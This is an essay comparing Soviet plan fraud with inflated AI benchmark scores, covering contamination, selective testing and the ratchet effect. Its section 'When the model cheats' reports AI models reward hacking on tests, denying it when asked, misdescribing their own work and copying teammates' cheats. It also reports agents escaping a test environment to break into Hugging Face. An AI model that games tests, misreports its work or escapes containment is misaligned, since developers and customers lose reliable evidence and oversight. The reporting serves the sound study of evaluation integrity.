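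Luck in private testing cannot explain most of a 30-place fall. In Cohere's experiment, nine models sat within a 38-point gap. If models were spaced about as closely here, 30 places would correspond to well over 100 points. Choosing the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would add an expected 10 points. Most of the difference probably came from the customisation. The experimental version may really have been better at pleasing voters, but Meta's customers did not get it.

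Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, replied that the company would never do that. The model's fall to 32nd place on Arena isn't evidence that it did, because Arena voters write their own questions, so a model can't memorise them in advance.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

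LeCun's explanation of "fudged" describes real scores from different models, not invented numbers. Combining scores this way can still mislead customers badly. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, while another scores 65 and 78. If a company publishes the 80 and the 78 under one name, it appears to have a model that averages 79, but the better of the two versions averages only 71.5.

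LeCun's account goes further than Meta's disclosure at the launch, which identified a special version for only one ranking. It also suggests intent, since he said the purpose was to get better results. But he did not say Meta had trained on test questions, so he did not contradict Al-Dahle. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he was leaving to found his own company and was scathing about Meta's AI work. He may have had reasons to be harsh, but as chief scientist he was also well placed to hear what had happened.

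### Soofi S and the test labelled "train"

Soofi S is a German and English model built by a consortium of German research institutions with money from the federal economics ministry. The consortium launched the model in 2026 and reported that it beat other fully open models, meaning those released along with their training data and methods. The Decoder updated its article *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* on 24 July, after the team admitted that test questions had got into the training data.

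Part of the Soofi S training data consisted of reworded questions from 25 standard benchmarks. The team had meant to use only the practice questions that many benchmarks provide for training. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has no practice questions, but its publishers had put the whole test online in one file labelled "train". According to Droste and colleagues, the team's software selected files by label, so it collected the real test and added reworded versions of its questions to the training data in English and German.

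People outside the team found the benchmark questions in the published training data. The team then checked its software, confirmed the mistake and found that the same fault had affected three other benchmarks. It had not reported scores on those three, but it disclosed the problem so that nobody would mistake a high score on them for ability.

The team had tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing odd. During the later part of training, the score on GPQA's hardest set of questions rose gradually by 11 points, from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, compared with 18 points on a programming test and 9 on a test of science and mathematics. Nobody knows how much of the 11 points came from the leaked questions, but Droste and colleagues conclude that a small amount of reworded test material can produce a slow rise that looks just like real progress.

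The team removed GPQA from its results and recalculated every model's averages. Soofi S still led the fully open models, with 77.3 percent in English against 75.8 for the next best, and 85.3 percent in German against 79.4. The contamination therefore did not create its lead. The team also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests because it had included GPQA.

From now on the team will select files from a checked list and search its training data for runs of words that also occur in the tests. The list should prevent a repeat of this mistake. The word search may be less useful, since the leaked questions were reworded or translated and may share few phrases with the originals.

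No one has shown that the team intended any of this, and the fact that it published the evidence suggests an accident. The team did deliberately use practice questions from 25 benchmarks. This broke no rule, but it may have helped Soofi S more on familiar tests than it would help a user with new problems. On LBPP, a programming test designed to limit contamination, Soofi S scored 31.0 percent and a model with the same architecture scored 38.1 percent. Soofi S was ahead on two older English programming tests, but a single result on LBPP is too little to establish a pattern.

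If a company with secret training data made the same mistake, outsiders could not check the data to find it. Branford and Kraft describe such a case from December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking result on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and had agreed with Epoch AI, which built it, to keep this quiet until the announcement. OpenAI had promised not to train on the questions, but only verbally.

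Branford and Kraft treat this as a scandal that undermines the purpose of testing. The secrecy did give readers less reason to trust the score, but they present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The case therefore shows a conflict of interest, while contamination is only a possibility.

### When the model cheats

Even when a developer tests the released version of a model with a fair setup and clean data, the published score can be inflated because the model cheated during the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, the model might write code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. If nobody notices, the developer is deceived along with its customers, as a Soviet ministry was when it passed on a factory's false report in good faith.

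Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor safeguard against inflated results. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported testing five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

The same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In the Soofi S case, by contrast, people had put the test into the training data by mistake.

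On 1 December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published the newest comparison of how often AI models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the comparison used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

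These rates don't translate directly into inflated scores, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating. Suppose a model honestly solves 120 of a benchmark's 200 tasks and could exploit a grading flaw in 20 of the remaining 80. If it cheats on half of those 20, its score rises from 60 to 65 percent. If it cheats on 4 percent of them, it gains about one task. On a benchmark with secure grading, such as *OWE-Bench*, it gains almost nothing.

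A low rate of forbidden shortcuts may also depend on whether the model treats the task as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the researcher added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

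The researcher, peralice, at first thought the grader was wrongly accusing Fable 5.2, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded so honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The findings come from only a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a developer who reads a model's own summary of a test can miss cheating even while looking for it.

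Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code that passed the test without solving the problem.

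When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone saw this sentence and had no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. When the sentence was removed from the team instructions, four of 68 agents cheated with no record of teammates' work to look at. The instructions forbade cheating in both cases, so telling the agents what counted as success was enough to make many of them break the rule.

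When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Although the rejections signaled that cheating was unwelcome, agents could still learn how to cheat from the record.

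The models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that such rankings may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Most benchmarks give each problem to a model separately, which limits how much this kind of imitation can raise a score. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Vaid also planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents, and 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when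 those networks started a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. When one teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. After one warning that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade the shortcut, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did.

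## Who could check the figures, and who wanted to

Premise 3 is that the people being judged produce the number and others cannot or do not check it. In the Soviet Union, somebody outside the factory could nearly always check. As Harrison points out, the customer waiting for the goods knew when they failed to arrive. Yet in the 68 party cases with a known duration, the fraud had gone on for an average of seven to eight months. The Soviet record therefore contradicts "cannot check", but it raises the question of why so many people who knew the truth kept it to themselves.

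### What the buyer gained by keeping quiet

Suppose a machine works is due 100 tons of steel and receives 70. Its manager can report the steelworks to Moscow, but that won't produce the other 30 tons, and next month he will need steel from the same supplier. If he signs for the full 100 tons, the steelworks owes him the missing 30 tons and a favour. Harrison treats this as a debt that both sides expect the supplier to repay. But if Moscow suddenly raised the machine works' plan, its manager would need the missing steel at once and have less reason to protect the steelworks.

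State buying offices often lost nothing from farm frauds. They had their own plans to meet, so false receipts, such as those for the Ovruch potatoes, helped them as much as the farms. The townspeople who went without potatoes never saw the paperwork. In 1960, officials in Kalinin province counted nearly 20 tons of meat unfit for consumption towards the purchasing plan, and hoped to sell much of it back to the farms that had supplied it.

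Local party leaders could have stepped in, but they shared the credit when a plan succeeded. Some local bodies that should have objected helped instead. When the Krasnyi Kholm farms were buying butter in shops to resell to the state, the district's agricultural inspectorate advised farm accountants not to obstruct the cash payments. Harrison's counts of the people accused show how far such help extended.

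| People accused | Trials, 1946–47 | Party cases, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's managers and staff | 135 | 306 |
| The party committee inside the supplier | 0 | 18 |
| Buyers | 19 | 38 |
| Local party and government officials | 9 | 85 |
| Ministry officials | 0 | 7 |

Local officials made up 19 percent of the accused in the party cases but only 6 percent in the trials. Harrison thinks prosecutors were more timid when the suspects were more important. A Soviet statistical official likewise complained in a 1989 interview that the gunfire "weakens when the target becomes more significant". But the two sets of cases come from different years, and schemes run by local leaders became much more common in the late 1950s, after the trials. Two party cases also account for 140 of the 454 people in the right-hand column.

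### The centre's inspectors

The Soviet government had plenty of inspectors. "Everyone is checking up all the time," a former ministry official told Western interviewers. But each of the main checks had a weakness that a careful manager could exploit.

The statistical office was the obvious place to catch a false report. Grossman explained that its job was to supervise enterprises and planners as well as to collect figures, and he suspected that leaders separated it from Gosplan in 1948 as a counterweight to the planners. Its local branches answered to its head office, but it still had to build the national totals from the enterprises' own figures.

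The office also worked too fast to check much. It published the national results for 1958 on 16 January 1959, nine days before the deadline for enterprises' final annual reports. Grossman presumed its staff estimated any figures that had not arrived. He also thought the volume of forms caused honest mistakes and gave skilful accountants more places to hide false figures.

The State Bank could in principle trace payments between enterprises, which went through bank accounts that the rules kept separate from cash. But Harrison notes that, according to Gosplan's records, enterprises and farms could turn large deposits into cash when they needed to. Bank records were also little help in exposing a false sale if the payment was real. The buying office in Ovruch paid for potatoes that did not exist, so an official looking for the payment would have found it.

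The party control commission relied on complaints, and it sent roughly nine in ten of them back to local authorities, who might well be involved in a case of plan fraud.

The commission also proved more fraud close to Moscow. Half of its proven cases came from the fifth of the population living nearest the city, and only 7 percent from the fifth living farthest away. People in distant provinces were probably no more honest, since the farthest fifth accounted for 36 percent of the trials and the nearest fifth for less than 9 percent. In 1961, after the Riazan scandal, the commission admitted that it had received warnings about false reports in agriculture but had neither pieced them together nor told the Central Committee.

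Complaints also depended on insiders willing to inform. Harrison cites Nicholas Lampert's finding that Soviet informers took large risks for little reward. They usually accused colleagues or an immediate superior, who could retaliate long before anyone arrived from Moscow. Nearly everyone had broken some rule to get work done, so informers could be accused in turn. In June 1947 the government made it a crime not to report theft of state property, which suggests that too few people were reporting it voluntarily.

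Leaders in Moscow did not always want the truth either. They often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken the rules for his own benefit or for the sake of the plan, and experienced managers were scarce. An honest report on an impossible plan also exposed the mistake of whoever had set it. Harrison argues that in such cases a lie could suit everyone who knew about it.

In the Soviet case, premise 3 is mostly about motive, because the people best placed to check the figures had reasons to keep quiet. AI developers have rivals, critics and customers who would be glad to expose a false score, but they often lack the means to do so.

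### Which AI results outsiders can repeat

Models with open weights are the easiest to check, because anyone can download and run them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on CAISI's own servers rather than through the developer's service (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). A closed model is harder to study, but anyone who pays for access can give it the questions from a public benchmark.

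To repeat a published result, an outsider needs to know exactly how the developer obtained it. Running a test can cost more than a university group can afford. The released model may also differ from the one that received the published score, as happened with Llama 4.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how often this information is missing. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, they found scores from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none. Some developers may have described their settings in documents that the researchers' software missed.

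They found that for 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had published a result. That party was usually an outside tester, whose score nobody else had checked. Developers were the sole source for about 15 percent of results on agent benchmarks and less than 1 percent on safety benchmarks.

Private tests are the hardest to check. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate (how often the model states false information) of 4.2 percent on an internal test. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the announcement to show that the figure fell to 2 percent that afternoon and returned to 4.2 percent by the next evening. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Reuel and another Stanford researcher pointed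 out that the company's technical document didn't even give the number of questions in the test. Outsiders therefore could not tell which figure was right.

Some of the other changes were unfavourable to OpenAI. For example, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a healthcare benchmark. An engineer who runs benchmark research at another company told Forlini that numbers often shift in the last hours before a launch because developers are still changing the model and its settings. He wanted companies to explain what they had changed whenever they revised a score.

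Developers also disclose too little about their safety tests, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Its main criticism is that they seldom explain why a strong result on a test of dangerous knowledge should reassure anyone.

### What reruns have found

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, the hardest science questions in GPQA. It chose one leading model released between 2023 and 2025 from each of eight developers. Seven of the developers had published scores, which averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of the differences was statistically significant.

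This is a weak test for a single model, because a developer could have added about four points without the difference becoming significant. The average of the seven scores is more informative because its standard error is roughly one point. The scores are consistent with no inflation, but hard to reconcile with average inflation of five points.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger comparison from the AI safety fellowship programme SPAR, matched 194 scores reported by developers with independent ones. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

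This second average measures a difference between published numbers, and inflation may account for only part of it. An AI model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and the project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards "reasoning" versions of models. SPAR's *How We Built This* illustrates the method with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The comparison also covers benchmarks where the test setup can matter much more than it does for science questions.

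A model's score on a programming test can depend on the setup. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Epoch AI measured GPT-5.1 at 68 percent, while OpenAI had reported 76.3 percent. The article attributes the gap to the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' for similar reasons.

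In an extreme case, OpenAI published a score of 99.99 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, nearly matched that score, getting 99.9 percent when it gave the model a particularly powerful set of tools, but got 63 percent with its standard set. The dispute is over which setup a reader should care about, and rerunning the test cannot settle that.

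Reruns also can't reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score from an independent tester. Epoch AI's results are therefore good evidence that developers did not invent their GPQA scores, but not that the questions were new to the models. The Soofi S team's mistake shows how easily GPQA can get into training data.

### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's choice of tests

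A tester looking for memorised answers needs questions that developers have not seen. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on two held-out tests as well as public ones. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score, so false reporting probably doesn't explain the six-month difference. Most of the difference came from the choice of tests. The table compares DeepSeek's model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's figures.

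| CAISI's test | Held-out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | No | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | No | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming) | Yes | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 46% | 63% |

The two models are close on science and mathematics, but DeepSeek's trails by 16 and 17 points on the held-out tests. Training on public questions, or very similar ones, would produce this pattern. But DeepSeek's model also trails by 14 points on the cybersecurity test, which is not held out, so it may just be worse at long practical tasks. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

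They also don't prove that DeepSeek hid its bad results. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so DeepSeek could not have published a score on it. Critics can fairly say that the tests DeepSeek chose gave buyers too favourable a picture of the model, whether or not DeepSeek knew it.

Two months later, CAISI found much the same with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8. CAISI did reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores, and it agreed with Z.ai's other claim, that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. It also used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

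Sometimes an outside tester supports a developer's headline claim. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Artificial Analysis tested the Chinese company Moonshot's new model and agreed with the company that it would be the best model with open weights.

### FrontierMath and other interested testers

Some AI testers take money from the companies they test. In the best-known case, which Branford and Kraft criticise, OpenAI secretly paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

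Epoch AI later ran FrontierMath on the released version of o3 and got a lower score than OpenAI had advertised. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives several explanations. Epoch AI said the two tests may have used different question sets, one of 180 problems and the other of 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and ran with less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use.

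None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have trained on the questions or invented a result, though its customers received a weaker model than the one it had advertised. Epoch AI published a result that embarrassed the company that had paid for its benchmark, which is evidence of independence in this case but doesn't excuse the earlier secrecy.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part of a revised FrontierMath, and that its previous model scored at least 80 percent. Progress on these problems has been real and very large, regardless of how reliable the 2024 score was.

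The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that testers take money from several funders, so that they don't depend on any one of them, and keep AI companies off their boards. It also points out that the scores people quote most don't come from independent reruns. Correcting a score does little good if readers keep quoting the original.

A government tester can have interests too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models while an independent index shows a roughly constant one. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, though, which limits its freedom to pick ones that make Chinese models look bad. Its next report was also more favorable to China, judging GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model released six months earlier, compared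 with eight months for DeepSeek's model.

Outsiders can't fully reproduce CAISI's comparisons. For its capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the leading American models that the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it may make the American models look stronger than the versions customers use, especially in cybersecurity.

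Rival developers have the strongest motive to expose an inflated score, and staff at Cohere helped reveal the private testing on Chatbot Arena. But companies often copy one another's numbers when they announce a model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that Google had taken a score of 75.4 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 directly from Anthropic, so the matching scores in the two companies' tables come from a single measurement.

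Meta's table gave Opus 5 only 68.3 percent on that test, a low figure that one might expect from a competitor. On another benchmark, however, Meta reported 50.3 percent for Opus 5 and Anthropic reported 26.9 percent, so that gap doesn't suggest Anthropic inflated its own result. Marie thinks differences this large must come from the version of the benchmark, the tools, the budget or the scoring.

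### Customers who can leave

A Soviet factory that received 70 tons of steel instead of 100 knew how much was missing, but it mostly had to stay with its supplier. A company that buys access to an AI model can usually switch to another developer, but it may not know whether the model falls short of the developer's claims. If a model scores 80 percent on a programming benchmark but completes only half of the company's own programming jobs, the developer may have inflated the score, or the jobs may be harder than the benchmark tasks.

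Many users nevertheless rely more on experience than on published scores. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and five had known little or nothing about the public rankings. Most distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. The sample is small and entirely academic, so it is weak evidence of how a bank or a ministry buys AI.

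If larger buyers behave the same way, an inflated score may win a developer a trial but not a lasting customer. Investors and officials are less protected, because they can put money into a company without using its model for their own work. A disappointed customer also has little reason to warn them. It can cancel its subscription without publishing its test results, which leaves the developer's score unchanged.

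## Reasons to report less than the truth

Soviet managers often overstated their output at the end of a plan period, but at the start they had good reason to understate their factories' capacity. A low forecast could bring a low target, which was easier to meet. The argument from precedent includes the premise that reported numbers overstate results under pressure, but this fits only some of the figures managers sent to Moscow. AI developers may sometimes prefer a low number too, because a high score on certain tests can bring delays or restrictions.

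### Bargaining over capacity

Planners had to ask each factory how much it could make, because other factories depended on its goods. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Weitzman pointed out that the usual bonuses gave managers a strong incentive to understate that figure.

Planners knew that managers understated their capacity and adjusted for it, which hurt honest managers. Suppose planners believe that managers report only 80 percent of their capacity, so they divide every estimate by 0.8. A manager who can produce 100 tons and reports 80 gets a target of 100. If he tells the truth, he gets a target of 125, which he can't meet.

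Managers also kept reserves, which Joseph Berliner's emigrant informants called a safety factor, or insurance. A manager might order more steel than he needed, or keep quiet about a spare machine. Supplies often came late, so reserves were a sensible precaution as well as a way to win easy bonuses. But hoarding deprived other factories of steel and added to the shortages that had caused it. Few of Harrison's party cases involve such reserves, probably because managers could use them without accomplices.

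A manager who used his reserves to beat the plan by a wide margin risked a higher target next time, because planners based each target partly on the last result. Economists call this practice the ratchet. If he produced 120 tons against a plan of 100, the next plan might start from 120. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this an almost universal feature of economic planning.

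### What an extra ton was worth

Weitzman's 1980 model shows how much the ratchet weakens a bonus. Suppose a manager earns *b* rubles for each ton above his target, and planners then raise the next target by a fraction *λ* of the excess:

bonus = *b* × (output − target)

next target = target + *λ* × (output − target)

One extra ton this year earns *b* rubles now and raises next year's target by *λ* tons. If the extra ton doesn't affect next year's output, the manager's excess over the target shrinks by *λ* tons and he loses *bλ* rubles. The smaller excess also slows the next rise, so in the year after that his target is higher by only *λ*(1 − *λ*) tons. The effect keeps shrinking by the same factor each year.

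If the manager discounts the future at a rate *r*, a ruble next year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) rubles to him today. The extra ton is then worth

*b* − *bλ*/(1 + *r*) − *bλ*(1 − *λ*)/(1 + *r*)² − ...

Each loss is (1 − *λ*)/(1 + *r*) times the one before, so the losses form a geometric series that adds up to *bλ*/(*λ* + *r*). Subtracting this from *b* leaves

value of an extra ton = *br*/(*λ* + *r*) = *b*/(1 + *λ*/*r*)

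With *λ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the value is *b*/(1 + 5), or one sixth of the bonus. If the bonus is 6 rubles a ton, the manager gets 6 rubles this year, then loses 3 rubles next year, 1.50 the year after, 0.75 the year after that, and so on. The losses eventually add up to 6 rubles. He gains only because the bonus comes before the losses, and at a discount rate of 10 percent that timing is worth 1 ruble. He won't produce the ton if he values the trouble of producing it at more than 1 ruble.

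A manager who expects to move to another job soon cares less about future targets. At a discount rate of 100 percent, the same bonus keeps two-thirds of its value.

The same calculation applies to invented tons, because planners raise the target in response to the report. This may help explain why most of the managers in Harrison's party cases claimed to have only just met the plan. Once the bonus was safe, each further invented ton earned only a little and made the next plan harder. A small lie was also easier to hide, so the ratchet need not be the main reason.

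The formula describes a motive for Soviet managers to hold back output but does not measure how much they held back. The ratchet effect is difficult to measure even in modern companies. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) found that the statistical tests in earlier research could detect a ratchet effect where none existed, and proposed a new test.

### Three bonus rates

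The Soviet government tried to make honest forecasts pay. From 1971 it introduced a scheme, compulsory for every enterprise, in which the bonus depended on the target a manager chose as well as on what he produced. Planners first gave him a tentative target and a tentative bonus. He could then choose a higher or lower target, and three rates determined what he received:

- *β* for each ton he added to the tentative target (he lost the same amount for each ton he took off)
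- *α* for each ton he produced above his chosen target
- *γ*, as a penalty, for each ton by which he missed it

The scheme works only if *α* < *β* < *γ*. Soviet instructions set *α* at least 30 percent below *β* and *γ* at least 30 percent above *β*.

Suppose the tentative target is 80 tons with a bonus of 200 rubles, and the rates are 7, 10 and 13 rubles. The manager knows he can produce 100 tons.

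| Target he chooses | Planned bonus (rubles) | Adjustment after producing 100 tons | Bonus received (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 20 extra tons at 7 rubles: +140 | 340 |
| 100 | 400 | None | 400 |
| 120 | 600 | 20 missing tons at 13 rubles: −260 | 340 |

The manager does best by forecasting truthfully. If he forecasts too little, he earns 7 rubles instead of 10 on each ton he left out. If he forecasts too much, he gains 10 rubles on each ton he can't deliver but then loses 13.

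A manager is seldom certain what he can produce. Weitzman showed that an uncertain manager should choose the target he has a probability of (*γ* − *β*)/(*γ* − *α*) of reaching. If *α* is 7, *β* is 10 and *γ* is 13, that probability is 3/6, or an even chance. If planners raise the penalty, *γ*, to 19 rubles, the probability rises to 9/12, so he will promise only what he expects to deliver three times out of four. Planners might want such caution from a steelworks, because a shortage of steel stops work in many other factories. Weitzman saw no sign that planners had seriously studied how to set the rates.

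The scheme rewarded managers for forecasting honestly, but not for reporting their output honestly. A manager who promised 100 tons and produced 95 would lose 65 rubles, and he could avoid the loss by reporting five tons he hadn't produced. In Weitzman's version, though, he would no longer lose his whole bonus for falling one ton short.

The ratchet makes even an honest forecast costly over several years. Suppose the last 20 tons take extra work that the manager would do for 60 rubles. If he forecasts 100 tons and produces them, he earns 400 rubles in the first year, or 340 after subtracting 60 for the extra work. If he forecasts 80 tons and produces only 80, he earns 200, so honesty gains him 140 rubles that year.

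Planners now know that the factory can produce 100 tons. If they make that the next tentative target and leave the bonus at 200 rubles, the manager who revealed his capacity is left with 140 after allowing for the work, while a manager who had hidden it would still get 200. The manager who revealed it loses 60 rubles every year, and by the fourth year he is worse off overall than if he had hidden it.

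The Soviet rules gave some protection against the ratchet because they fixed each year's tentative targets and rates at the start of a five-year plan. In this example, the manager would gain 140 rubles a year for five years, or 700 in all, and the later losses would take almost 12 years to cancel that gain. Weitzman thought this delay would make the ratchet much less serious, but he left it out of his 1976 calculations because it was too messy. Snowberger began to add the delay in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977), with an analysis of two periods.

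The protection depended on planners keeping their word after they had learned what a factory could do. The rules contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary circumstances, and Soviet authorities had adjusted earlier schemes when some enterprises earned much more than others. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides on the Soviet economy that the scheme failed because planners responded to good results with higher targets. That fits the theory, but the slides are weak evidence for what happened across Soviet industry. Weitzman, writing while enterprises were still switching to the scheme, called it a clever innovation and reserved judgment on how it would work.

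### When an AI developer gains from a low score

On ordinary benchmarks, an AI developer has little reason to hide what its model can do. Investors may expect more after a good result, but no planner adds a fixed share of it to the company's next target. A company that withheld its best model to keep expectations low could lose customers to a rival.

Experiments support the idea that competition weakens the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because employers respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that competition for labour nearly eliminated an otherwise substantial ratchet effect. Soviet factory directors had no competing planning system to turn to. The experiments concerned employers and workers, so they are only a rough guide to AI companies, but they suggest that the Soviet habit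 of hiding capacity won't simply carry over to a market with several developers.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are different because a high score can lead to safeguards or delay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers have published safety frameworks naming capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The frameworks link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

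Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that completes half the tasks in such a test. A model that completes 49 percent can go on sale immediately, while one that completes 51 percent must wait three months for better safeguards. The developer has an incentive to misreport, like a Soviet director at 99 percent of the plan, but it benefits from a lower figure rather than a higher one.

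At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that such commitments depend on accurate capability tests, and that the tests were not on track to support them. The warning was about the quality of the tests, not whether developers reported the results honestly.

A test can easily give too low a result by accident. Faulty settings lowered Soofi S's score when it was first tested on mathematics, and its developers had a strong reason to look for the fault because the low score made their work look bad. A developer that gets a reassuringly low score on a weapons test has much less reason to look for a fault, and its customers won't complain about the score.

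Developers have a motive to understate dangerous capabilities, and they usually control the tests. Neither fact is evidence that any developer has done so deliberately. But a developer may also want a high score in a field such as cybersecurity, where the skills that worry governments are useful to paying customers.

Both leading American developers have recently accepted delays for safety. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment, even though the pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These decisions count against the idea that commercial pressure always outweighs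 safety. But OpenAI was responding to an escape, and Anthropic said it was acting in advance of any problem, so neither case shows what a developer would do if it alone had seen a score just above a threshold.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something like the reverse of a Soviet plan, a shared limit that developers would promise not to exceed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

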